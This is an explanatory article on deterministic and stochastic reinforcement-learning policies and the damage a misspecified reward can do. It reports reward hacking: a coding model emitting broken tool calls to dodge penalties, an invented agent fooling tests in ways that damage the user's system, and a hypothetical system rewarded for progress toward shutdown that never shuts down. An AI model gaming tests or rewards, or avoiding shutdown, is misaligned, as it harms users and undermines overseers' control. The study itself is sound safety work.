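# Stochastic and deterministic policies in reinforcement learning, and their safety when the reward is misspecified

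## What are deterministic and stochastic policies?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from a numerical signal called reward. The agent tries actions and receives rewards, and training makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers have used the method to build game-playing programs and robot controllers, and since about 2022 to shape the answers of language models. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in every situation. A deterministic policy takes one fixed action in each situation, while a stochastic policy draws its action from a probability distribution in at least some situations, as if rolling a weighted die.

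The difference matters for safety because designers seldom write a reward that matches what they want. An error in the reward will affect an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action differently from an agent that only favours that action, and it is not obvious in advance which will do more damage.

### The decision problem

Researchers usually model the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, builds an MDP from five parts, using the recurring example of a drone that works as a flying mobile-phone mast. The states describe the situation, including the drone's position, its remaining charge and its users' locations. The actions are the choices open to the drone, such as moving, hovering or flying off to recharge. The transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) give the chance of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state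 s. The reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each step, and might add points for good service and subtract points for energy use and collisions. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that, once the current state and action are known, the earlier history adds nothing to a prediction of what happens next. Whether this holds depends on how the designers define the state. In Bista's example, it fails for a robot that sees a single camera image but not its own speed, because the same action after two identical images can lead to different results.

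An agent's return is the sum of its rewards, with later ones shrunk by the discount factor:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose hovering over a crowd earns the drone 3 on each of two steps, after which the battery dies and it earns nothing. Recharging earns nothing on the first step and then 3 on each of the next four. With γ = 0.9, the return is 5.7 for hovering and about 9.3 for recharging. With γ = 0.3, hovering has the higher return, 3.9 against about 1.3. The discount factor is therefore part of the objective the designers specify, and a badly chosen one can make a short-sighted policy optimal under that objective.

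A policy's return varies from run to run because of chance, so the usual objective is the expected return, which is the average return over all possible runs, with each run weighted by its probability.

### Values, greedy policies and the form policies take

The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The value of a state is the average of its action values, weighted by the policy's probabilities. If two actions have values 4 and 1, a policy that takes them 75% and 25% of the time gives the state a value of 3.25, and a policy that always takes the better one gives it a value of 4.

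The greedy policy is the deterministic policy that takes the action with the highest estimated value in each state. During training, the agent's estimates are imperfect. With perfect estimates, an agent in a standard discounted MDP would gain nothing from randomness. As Bista notes, such an MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, essentially because an average of action values can't exceed the largest of them.

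The mode of a stochastic policy is the deterministic policy that always takes the stochastic policy's most likely action. It can differ from a greedy policy, because the most likely action may not have the highest value.

Most modern agents store their policy in a neural network that usually outputs a distribution, even if the designers later discard the randomness. OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL* describes two common forms. A categorical policy suits a finite set of actions and gives each action a probability. A diagonal Gaussian policy suits continuous actions, such as the force at each joint of a robot. It centres a bell curve on a preferred value for each joint and samples from each curve independently.

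A language model is a categorical policy. Its state is the text so far, its action is the next token, and the program that runs the model normally samples that token from the model's probabilities. Analyses often treat a whole answer as one action, which makes the task a single decision with the prompt as the state.

### Where the randomness comes from

Two runs of the same agent can differ for separate reasons, and discussions of "random" agents often blur them.

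A deterministic policy does not guarantee a predictable outcome, because the environment may be random. A gust of wind can push the drone off course whether or not its policy is deterministic.

An agent with a stochastic policy will sometimes choose different actions when put in exactly the same state many times. If the action stays the same and only the consequences vary, the randomness is in the environment rather than in the policy.

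Exploration adds noise to an agent's choices during training. An agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest can get stuck: if its first few tries of a good action happen to go badly, it never tries that action again and never corrects the estimate. A common remedy is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes the best-rated action with probability 1 − ε and picks at random from all actions with probability ε. With three actions and ε = 0.1, it takes the best-rated action about 93.3% of the time and each of the others about 3.3%. Designers can switch this noise off after training, which leaves a deterministic policy. Exploration also carries safety risks during training, since a drone cannot crash thousands of times in the real world to find out what works. The question of whether randomness reduces the effects of a flawed reward, however, mostly concerns random choices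 made by the policy itself, which can continue for as long as the agent is in use.

### Measuring randomness: entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over actions. For a policy π in a single state,

H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a),

where the sum runs over the actions and an action with probability zero contributes nothing. With two actions at 50% each, the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. At 90% and 10% it is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.33. A deterministic policy has entropy zero.

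Entropy takes no account of which actions are likely. A policy that takes a harmless action 90% of the time and a dangerous one 10% of the time has the same entropy as a policy with those numbers swapped. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares a policy with a second one, often a reference policy π0 whose behaviour the designers already know:

KL(π ‖ π0) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / π0(a)).

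If a reference policy takes each of two actions half the time and a new policy takes them 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be zero if the policies were identical. Swapping the two policies in the formula changes the divergence to about 0.51.

The support of a policy is the set of actions to which it gives more than zero probability. If π takes an action outside the support of π0, the divergence is infinite, but an action that π0 takes once in a million tries adds only a finite amount.

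Both quantities can be added to the training objective. An entropy bonus raises the objective when the policy is more spread out, and a KL penalty lowers it when the policy departs from the reference policy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard objective for training language models on human feedback as the expected reward minus a weight times the KL divergence from a reference model. It writes the weight as β, while other works call it the temperature and write it as τ. When the weight is positive, the best policy is generally stochastic, with probabilities that grow exponentially with reward.

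### Proxy rewards and true rewards

The true reward is the reward function that expresses what the designers want, and the proxy reward is the one the agent trains on. The two coincide in a few domains. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives chess as an example where the reward is easy to specify: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for every other position. For most tasks, nobody can specify the right reward for every situation, so designers use something they can measure. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists everyday substitutes, such as user ratings in place of helpful conversation and passing tests in place of working code.

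Some differences between the two functions are harmless. Doubling all the rewards in a single decision, or adding 5 to each, does not change how the options rank. Reward misspecification means a difference that can change which behaviour is best. Wang and colleagues' definition is slightly broader and includes any failure of the proxy to preserve the true order of preference, even between two poor options.

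A misspecified reward can lead to reward hacking, in which proxy return rises while true return falls. Cursor's coding model, Composer, is a clear example. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the training process at first discarded every example with an invalid tool call, which is a malformed request to read a file or run a command. The model learned to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided the negative reward. Broken calls do nothing for the user, and the developers removed the incentive by counting them as failures.

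Definitions of reward hacking differ in what they compare. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites a 2022 definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a proxy is "hackable" if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. The paper objects that this leaves open whether the trained policy does well, badly or catastrophically. The objection seems fair, since nearly any imperfect proxy will misrank some pair of policies that training never reaches. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a more practical test from Laidlaw and colleagues, under which hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a reference policy.

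### A running example

The following example shows how these definitions interact. A coding agent must fix a bug by choosing one of three actions. Action A is an exploit that fools the automatic tests and damages the user's system. Action B is a sound repair. Action C is a weak repair that does no harm but helps little. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Action | Proxy reward | True reward | Probability under the reference policy π0 |
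|---|---|---|---|
| A (exploit) | 1.0 | −10 | 1% |
| B (sound) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 49% |
| C (weak) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% |

Later calculations use this table. The reference policy is cautious in that it almost never takes the exploit, but it is not especially competent. Its true return is 0.01 × (−10) + 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.50 × 0.2, or about 0.44, and its proxy return is about 0.55.

The proxy is right about B and C but overrates A by 11 points. This error is hard to see from the reference policy's behaviour. A set of 100 independent draws from π0 contains no exploit about 37% of the time, and a designer who checked the proxy against such a set would find perfect agreement with the true reward. But the greedy policy for the proxy always takes A. Compared with π0, it raises the proxy return from 0.55 to 1.0 and lowers the true return from 0.44 to −10, which is reward hacking by any of the definitions.

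Mixed policies are harder to classify. Suppose a policy always takes B, with a return of 0.9 on both measures, and we move 2% of its probability to A. The proxy return rises to 0.902 while the true return drops to about 0.68. This change fits the description of reward hacking because the proxy return rises and the true return falls. But the new policy does not count as reward hacking when compared with the reference policy π0, because its true return is still above π0's 0.44, even though it takes the exploit twice as often. If p is the probability of A and the rest goes to B, the true return is 0.9 − 10.9p, which falls below π0's once p passes about 4.2%.

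## Why does maximising expected return favour a single action?

In the bug-fixing example, moving any probability from the sound repair B to the exploit A raises the proxy return. Expected reward is the average of the actions' rewards, weighted by their probabilities, so it is highest when the policy always chooses the action with the highest reward.

### One decision

Write π(A), π(B) and π(C) for the probabilities of the three actions. The expected proxy reward is

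J(π) = 1.0·π(A) + 0.9·π(B) + 0.2·π(C).

Because the probabilities sum to 1, the same quantity is

J(π) = 1.0 − 0.1·π(B) − 0.8·π(C).

So a policy's expected return falls by 0.1 for each unit of probability on B and by 0.8 for each unit on C. A policy that takes A and B half the time each has an expected return of 0.95, and only the policy that always takes A reaches the maximum of 1.

The objective is also linear in the action probabilities, so there are no diminishing returns. Moving one percentage point from B to A adds 0.001 whether A already has 1% of the probability or 98%. If A's proxy reward were 0.9001, the best policy would still take A every time. The size of the gap between the two rewards affects how much a mixture loses, but not which policy is best.

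### Many states

With several states, the agent has to compare long-run values instead of immediate rewards. In the small example below, the first three rows come from RL Theory's lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem*, and the fourth row gives the agent a choice in state 2 as well. The discount factor is 0.9.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | move | 0.5 | 2 |
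| 2 | stay | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | return | 0 | 1 |

Let V*(s) be the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state s. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V*(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) }.

The expression in braces is Q*(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. In the small problem, V*(1) = 10 and V*(2) = 9. In state 1, staying is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and moving is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6. In state 2, returning is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and staying is worth 8.6. The best policy therefore stays in state 1 and returns from state 2, even though returning gives no immediate reward.

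Each state is now a single decision with Q* in place of the reward, so the weighted-average argument applies again. An agent that tosses a fair coin once in state 1, and acts optimally afterwards, has an expected return of 9.3 instead of 10. If it tosses the coin on every visit to state 1, its expected return drops to about 5.2.

The full proof takes two steps. It must show that no other policy, even one that randomises or depends on the whole history, achieves a higher expected return.

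First, V*(s) can't exceed the right-hand side of the equation. Any policy's expected return is an average, over its possible first actions, of the immediate reward plus the discounted return from the next state, s′. The return from s′ is at most V*(s′), because the agent can't do better from s′ by remembering how it got there. *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) makes this precise with an "offset" policy, which starts in s′ and acts as the original policy would have acted after the history that led there. The offset policy is one of the available policies, so its value can't exceed V*(s′).

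Second, take the greedy policy that picks a maximising action in every state. Following it for one step from s and then receiving V* of the next state gives an expected return of at least V*(s). The same holds from the next state, so following it for k steps before receiving V* also gives at least V*(s). The V* term is discounted by γᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows, so the greedy policy's own expected return is at least V*(s). It can't be more, since V*(s) is the maximum.

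The greedy policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. The same policy is optimal from every starting state, which is not obvious, since different starting states might have required different policies. *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (2014) credits this result to Bellman's 1957 work. *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) contains a computer-checked proof for finite discounted problems, although the proof assumes that policies depend only on the current state.

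### The same result as geometry

The second proof looks at all policies together. It describes each policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often, with discounting, the policy visits each pair of state and action:

μ(s, a) = Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The entries add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. Some authors multiply by 1 − γ to turn the measure into a probability distribution, as Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) do in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*. The expected return is then the sum of reward times occupancy,

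J = Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a),

because each visit to a pair contributes that pair's reward with the right discount. This is linear in μ, even in problems with many steps.

Not every table of numbers is a possible occupancy measure, since an agent can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere. If ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s, the entries must be non-negative and must satisfy one flow constraint per state:

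Σₐ μ(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ p(s | s′, a′) μ(s′, a′),

where the last sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′). The left side is the discounted time the agent spends in s, and the right side counts starts in s plus discounted arrivals. Conversely, any table that meets the constraints belongs to some policy, and dividing each entry by its state's total gives that policy's action probabilities. RL Theory also shows that every history-dependent policy has the same occupancy measure as some policy without memory, so this description leaves nothing out.

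In their survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) write the task in this form as a linear programme, which means maximising a linear function subject to linear constraints. The constraints define a polytope, a bounded shape with flat faces, such as a polygon or a cube.

The coding agent makes a single decision, so its occupancy measure is the three action probabilities. The polytope is a triangle whose corners are "always A", "always B" and "always C", and the reference policy is a point inside it.

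The two-state problem also gives a triangle. Suppose the agent starts in state 1. There are four entries and two flow constraints, which leaves two free numbers. Put μ(1, stay) on a horizontal axis and μ(2, return) on a vertical axis. The possible occupancy measures then fill a right-angled triangle with these corners:

- At (0, 0) the agent moves to state 2 and stays there, with a return of 5.
- At (10, 0) it stays in state 1 for ever, with a return of 10.
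- At (0, 4.74) it shuttles between the two states, with a return of about 2.6.

Stochastic policies fill in the rest of the triangle. Tossing a fair coin to choose the action in both states gives the point (2.75, 2.25), with a return of 5.25. The return anywhere on the triangle is 5 + 0.5 × (horizontal coordinate) − 0.5 × (vertical coordinate), so points with equal return lie on parallel straight lines. The line with the highest return touches the triangle only at the corner (10, 0).

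There are four deterministic policies but only three corners, because an agent that stays in state 1 never reaches state 2, so its planned action there does not affect the occupancy measure. In *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) prove that, in general, policies share an occupancy measure only if they agree in every state they visit.

The corners of such a polytope are exactly the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. If a policy mixes two actions in a state it visits, changing the mixture in that state alone moves its occupancy measure along a straight segment, in either direction. The measure therefore lies between two others and can't be a corner. Conversely, every deterministic policy's measure is a corner. If it were the average of two different measures, both would be zero wherever it is zero. Both would then come from policies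 that take the same single action in each state they visit, so the two measures would be identical, which is a contradiction.

Every point of a polytope is a weighted average of its corners. Since the return is linear, a policy's return is the same weighted average of the corners' returns, so some corner does at least as well as the policy. This is the same argument as for a single decision, with deterministic policies in place of actions. Van Roy draws a similar triangle for a three-state problem in which the agent maximises average reward, and the maximum is again the corner farthest in the direction of the reward.

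Expected return is linear in the occupancy measure but not in the action probabilities. On the bottom edge of the triangle, the agent mixes "stay" and "move" in state 1 and never returns from state 2. Choosing each action with probability 1/2 puts it less than a tenth of the way from the left corner to the right one. To get halfway, it has to choose "stay" about 91% of the time, because a single "move" ends its time in state 1. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) gives the corresponding conversion formula for long-run average costs and proves that neighbouring corners differ in the action taken in exactly one state.

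The linear programme is also useful in practice. A problem with 20 states and four actions in each has about a trillion deterministic policies, but its linear programme has only 80 variables and 20 flow constraints.

The two proofs are closely related. Every linear programme has a dual, a companion problem with the same optimal value. In the dual that Brekelmans and colleagues derive for this case, the numbers V(s) are made as small as possible while V(s) stays at least r(s, a) plus the discounted value of the next state for every action. At the optimum, only actions that meet this bound exactly can have positive occupancy. In the two-state problem, "move" falls short by 1.4 in state 1, so the best occupancy measure gives it zero. The Bellman equation is therefore also the condition that determines which corner is optimal.

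### Ties

A stochastic policy can be optimal when actions tie for the highest Q* in a state, but only if it chooses solely among those actions. Lee (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point*, gives a short proof that a deterministic policy is optimal exactly when it picks an action with the highest Q* in every state, and the same reasoning covers policies that randomise among such actions. If only the return from a given starting state matters, the condition applies only to states the agent can reach from there.

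In a tie, the sliding line stops at an edge or a face instead of a single corner. If staying in state 1 gave a reward of 0.5 instead of 1, the return would no longer depend on the horizontal coordinate. The whole bottom edge would then be optimal, including every mixture of "stay" and "move" in state 1. The corners at its two ends would also be optimal, so even with a tie there is still an optimal deterministic policy.

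Ties can be common. RL Theory notes that duplicating an action in every state is enough to create them, and coarse rewards create them too. Suppose the coding agent's developers replace their graded proxy with a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise, and that A and B both pass while C fails. Every mixture of A and B now gets the maximum reward of 1. The true return of these mixtures ranges from 0.9 down to −10, but the objective ranks them equally. The agent's behaviour will then depend on its starting point and the details of the training algorithm.

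Wu and colleagues study this dependence in a security setting, where the defender of a computer network lures an attacker with fake machines. The standard calculation assumes that an attacker who is indifferent between targets will choose the one the defender prefers. Wu and colleagues show that the defender's result can depend heavily on that assumption, and that in some problems no permitted change to the attacker's rewards removes the tie. They propose leaving a margin, so that the preferred behaviour is strictly better for the attacker in everything the defender cares about. This is possible whenever the defender can reach the best result without using the whole reward budget.

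Exact ties are unlikely, however, when rewards are finely graded. A learned reward model will rarely give two different answers the same score, and a policy that maximises expected return will choose the higher-scoring answer no matter how small the difference.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to whichever reward function is being maximised. For the coding agent, the best policy is "always A" under the proxy reward and "always B" under the true reward, and both policies are deterministic. The harm arises because the two rewards have different best actions. How small an error in the proxy can cause this is a separate question.

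Training may not reach an optimal corner even though one exists. Exact algorithms do reach one in small problems with known transition probabilities. Lee shows that in value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly to a table of estimates, the greedy policy becomes optimal after finitely many rounds, although the estimates themselves may only approach their limits. A language model's output layer gives every token a probability above zero, so the model can approach a corner but never reach it, and developers may stop training long before it gets close. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post about a paper of the same name, describes optimisation as a path through this polytope. A commenter there objects that reinforcement learning on language models is probably very unlike direct ascent in the space of occupancy measures. That seems right to me as a caution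 about the path, but it doesn't affect where the maximum lies.

### Assumptions

The result depends on several conditions, and a later section takes up the cases where they fail.

A deterministic optimal policy exists when the states and actions are finite, though finiteness is not always necessary. With infinitely many actions, there may be no best one. RL Theory gives the example of actions a = 1, 2, 3, … with rewards 1 − 1/a, where every action has a better one, so no policy is optimal. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2023) proves for a much wider class of state spaces that every finite corner occupation measure comes from a deterministic policy.

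The case for a single action assumes that the agent observes the state. If it acts only on its current observation, and several states look alike, it may need randomness. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) proves that an optimal policy of this kind can still be deterministic wherever the observation identifies the state. Some problems do not require randomness even though observation is incomplete. *Optimal feedback control under stepwise equilibration and partial observation* (2026) considers a controller that adjusts a physical system after each noisy measurement to spend as little work as possible. The system settles back into equilibrium between steps, so the controller needs only the latest measurement and the current setting, and a deterministic rule is optimal.

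The argument for a single action assumes one known reward function. It still holds for several objectives if the designers add them up with fixed weights, because the sum is a single reward. Luo and Pappas show that if the designers combine K objectives non-linearly, the best policy may have to be a mixture of as many as K deterministic policies.

The argument for a single action requires the criterion to be expected return, which counts a rare disaster only in proportion to its probability. According to *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025), an optimal deterministic policy exists for discounted, long-run average and finite-horizon problems. With a finite horizon, though, the best action may depend on how many steps remain, as it would for a drone near the end of its shift.

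Finally, the problem must contain nothing beyond the reward and the flow constraints. A limit on average energy use, for instance, cuts through the polytope and creates new corners, some of which correspond to stochastic policies. Piunovskiy and Zhang prove that, under mild conditions, a problem with J such limits has a solution that mixes at most J + 1 deterministic policies. An entropy bonus or KL penalty leaves the polytope unchanged but makes the objective curved, so the maximum can lie in the interior.

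## How badly can a greedy policy fail when the reward is slightly wrong?

In the bug-fixing example, the greedy policy takes the exploit A because its proxy reward is 0.1 higher than that of the sound repair B. The policy's true return is −10, while always taking B would return 0.9. The regret is therefore 10.9, more than a hundred times the gap in proxy reward.

The size of the gap does not limit the loss. If A's proxy reward were 0.8999 instead of 0.9001, the greedy policy would take B, so a change of 0.0002 in one proxy reward can lower the true return by 10.9.

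A reward function sets a direction in the polytope of occupancy measures, and the best policy corresponds to the corner farthest in that direction. Most small changes in direction leave the same corner farthest. At a few critical directions, two corners tie, and a slight change past the tie moves the optimum from one to the other, which may be far away. The greedy policy skips the mixtures in between, though entropy and KL penalties soften the jump, as a later section explains.

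*The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves that the map from rewards to optimal policies is discontinuous. When several actions tie for best, raising the reward for one of them by an arbitrarily small amount makes it the only best action. The policy jumps even if the agent had been breaking ties at random. Such jumps are rare among all possible rewards, though. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives the example of an agent on a line whose reward is c times its position. The agent should go right when c is positive and left when c is negative, so a small change in c changes the optimal policy only when c is near zero. But designers seldom know how close their reward is to such a point.

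### What counts as a slight error

The proxy's gap between A and B is 0.1, but its error about A is 11. If no reward in the proxy is off by more than d, the greedy policy loses at most 2d in a single decision, because the proxy can overrate the chosen action by d and underrate the best one by d. A commenter on the *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* blog post uses this bound to argue that in the usual failures the proxy is not even approximately right. The commenter's example is the British offer of a reward for dead snakes. The number of dead snakes was a fair measure of success until the offer led people to farm snakes, and then it was not even roughly right. The exploit in the running example is the same kind of error, since the proxy is perfect on everything the reference policy usually does.

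In a task with many steps, errors accumulate and the possible loss grows to 2d/(1 − γ), which is 20d at γ = 0.9 and 200d at γ = 0.99. A small error at each step can therefore cause a large total loss.

### A little credit for a stepping stone

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, construct a task in which a common and well-meant error produces the worst possible result. The error is to give some reward for progress towards a goal as well as for reaching it. Their task has three states and two actions:

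| State | True reward | "Move" leads to | "Stay" leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | stepping stone with probability ε, otherwise common state | common state |
| Stepping stone | −1 | goal | stepping stone |
| Goal | M | common state | common state |

M is large and ε is small. The designers want the highest long-run average reward per step. The agent can reach the goal only through the stepping stone, which gives a reward of −1, and it can't stay at the goal.

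With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves spends about 100 steps in the common state, one on the stepping stone and one at the goal, then starts again. It earns 99 every 102 steps, and this average of 0.97 per step is the best possible. The worst policy moves to the stepping stone and stays there forever, averaging −1.

Now suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the stepping stone a reward of 5 instead of −1. Under the proxy, staying there earns 5 per step, while going round the cycle earns 105 every 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step. The policy that maximises the proxy therefore stays on the stepping stone, and its true average reward is −1 per step. The same happens even if the proxy gives the stepping stone a reward of only 1, a hundredth of the reward for the goal.

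Marklund and colleagues define this kind of error, which they call conflation, with the help of the value function V*. Because they use average reward, V*(s) here measures how much extra reward the agent can expect from starting in s, relative to the best long-run average. A proxy r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β if, for some c > 0 and some constant k,

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V*, with β between 0 and 1 and above 0.

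The constants are there because rescaling or shifting a reward does not change how it ranks policies. If the common state has value 0 in the example, the stepping stone has a value of about 97 and the goal about 99. These values are close because the stepping stone is one step from the goal. A proxy that gives V* a weight of 5% therefore gives the stepping stone a reward of about 3.9, and the optimum has already switched at a weight of 2.1%.

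Their theorem says that this happens for any fixed degree of conflation. However small β is, once M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the average proxy reward has a true average of exactly −1. The proof in the extended version by Marklund and colleagues first finds the condition under which staying on the stepping stone beats the cycle:

r̂(stone) > (r̂(common) + ε·r̂(goal)) / (1 + ε).

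It then shows that conflation of degree β or more guarantees this whenever ε < β/3 and M > 9/β². For β = 5%, the second condition requires M above 3,600, although M = 100 is enough in the example.

The result is easier to see in the polytope, drawn with the share of time on the stepping stone on the horizontal axis and the share at the goal on the vertical axis. The possible policies fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0) for staying in the common state, (1, 0) for staying on the stepping stone, and (0.0098, 0.0098) for the best cycle. The triangle is about a hundred times as wide as it is high, because no policy can visit the goal often. The true reward points almost straight up, nearly perpendicular to the triangle's long, almost flat upper edge. Turning the reward by just over one degree takes it past the perpendicular, and the optimum moves from the best cycle to staying on the stepping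 stone.

A stochastic policy can avoid this failure. An agent that always moves from the common state, and tosses a fair coin at each step on the stepping stone to decide whether to leave, spends two steps there on average instead of one. Its average true reward is about 0.95, close to the best possible. However, this policy has a lower return under the misspecified proxy than staying put, so an optimiser that reached it would keep changing it.

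Conflation can also arise when the reward is learned. Developers often learn a reward function from people's choices between short stretches of behaviour, assuming that people choose the stretch with more reward. But a person may choose a stretch because it leads somewhere good. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way, and each comparison is between single steps from the same state, the learned reward equals V* plus a constant. Conflation is then complete, and with ε = 0.01 the agent ends up on the stepping stone for any M above about 1.01.

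Several known failures follow this pattern. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key, and an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top rung indefinitely. Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that an agent steering a bicycle, rewarded for getting closer to its destination, learned to circle the destination. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI system whose designers want it to shut down. If the system is rewarded for steps towards shutdown, it can collect that reward indefinitely by never shutting down.

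A designer can reward progress safely by also penalizing its reversal. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, for any function Φ of the state, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If Φ is positive on the stepping stone, the agent gains reward by arriving but gets no reward for waiting there, or a slightly negative one when γ is below 1. The harmful proxy instead rewards the agent for every step it spends there.

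Marklund and colleagues say their theorem covers only this example. They expect similar trouble when high-reward states are hard to revisit and some promising state with low reward is easy to stay in. They also think their exact definition of conflation is too narrow for real learned rewards. The example shows that a nearly right reward does not, in general, prevent failure, though the example depends partly on M being so large. An error of 2 on the stepping stone is tiny compared with a reward of 100 but twice the best achievable average reward.

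### Why almost any proxy can misrank some policies

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) identify exactly which proxies are immune to such problems under a strict standard. As the first section noted, they call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Whether such a pair exists depends on the set of policies considered, and a tie under one reward does not count. If the set contains no such pair, the two rewards are unhackable, and switching between policies in the set can never raise the return on one reward while lowering the return on the other.

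A pair of rewards is obviously unhackable if one is constant across all policies, and so gives no guidance, or if both rank all policies identically, which makes the proxy's error harmless. Skalse and colleagues prove that these are the only unhackable pairs over the set of all stochastic policies.

The reason is that returns are linear in the occupancy measure. In the coding agent's triangle of policies, the policies with the same true return as a given interior policy lie on one line through it, and those with the same proxy return lie on another. If the lines cross, they divide the surrounding area into four wedges. In two of these, one return rises while the other falls, so any policy there forms a misranked pair with the original policy. An unhackable pair of rewards must therefore have the same line through the point. All other equal-return lines are parallel to it, so the two rewards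 rank all policies either identically or in exactly opposite orders, and opposite orders are hackable.

The same argument works with many states, where the lines become higher-dimensional planes. Because it needs only a small neighbourhood of policies, Skalse and colleagues extend it to policies whose proxy return is close to the maximum, and to policies with only a little randomness, such as those that take one action with probability at least 99% in every state.

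A finite set of policies, such as the set of all deterministic ones, has no such neighbourhoods. For these sets, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has some imperfect proxy that is unhackable but not constant. They gradually change the true reward into its opposite. The first policies to change order must tie before they do, and the reward at that point still separates some other policies and reverses none. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem, which fails if the policies' occupancy measures all lie on one line. With two policies, for instance, a proxy must agree with the true order, reverse it or be constant.

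The extra freedom can be small. In one problem with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues found that reward functions can produce 12 of the 24 possible rankings of these policies. In each of those 12, only one pair of policies could be tied without making all four equal.

Their example of a cleaning robot shows that restricting a robot to deterministic policies can make a proxy unhackable. The true reward is 1 for each of three rooms that the robot cleans, and the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either always or never clean a given room, the proxy is unhackable. If the robot can also choose at random, the proxy is hackable. Cleaning the attic one day in ten and doing nothing otherwise has a proxy return of 0.1 and a true return of 0.1, while cleaning only the kitchen every day has a proxy return of 0 and a true return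 of 1.

The theorem concerns whether a set of policies contains a misranked pair. The set of stochastic policies contains all the deterministic ones, so it has at least as many pairs to misrank, but this does not make stochastic policies more dangerous. The robot that maximises the proxy cleans the attic and the bedroom, and perhaps the kitchen as well, so its true return is 2 or 3. Both misranked policies are poor, and an agent that optimises the proxy well ends up with neither.

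The result for deterministic policies also doesn't guarantee that a designer's particular proxy is safe. The coding agent's proxy misranks two deterministic policies, "always A" and "always B". A stochastic policy's return is an average of the deterministic policies' returns, so its true return can't be lower than that of the worst deterministic policy.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and note that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and "cannot be safely optimized". That goes further than the theorem, which doesn't establish how much true return could be lost or whether training will find a misranked pair. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a narrower test, comparing only a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for a repaired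 proxy, and proves that the repaired proxy does not misrank them.

### Why true return often rises before it falls

Training moves a policy through the polytope gradually, so the harm depends on how far the policy gets. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind the blog post, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues explain why the true return often improves at first and then declines. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

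The paper measures the difference between two rewards by the angle between them, after removing any part that can't affect how policies rank. At 0°, the rewards rank all policies identically. If training starts at a policy inside the polytope and moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest, the true return rises too, as long as the angle is below 90°. Eventually the path reaches a face of the polytope and turns to follow it in whichever direction still raises the proxy return. The true return may now fall, but only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the face. The path may meet many faces, and the true return could start falling at any of them.

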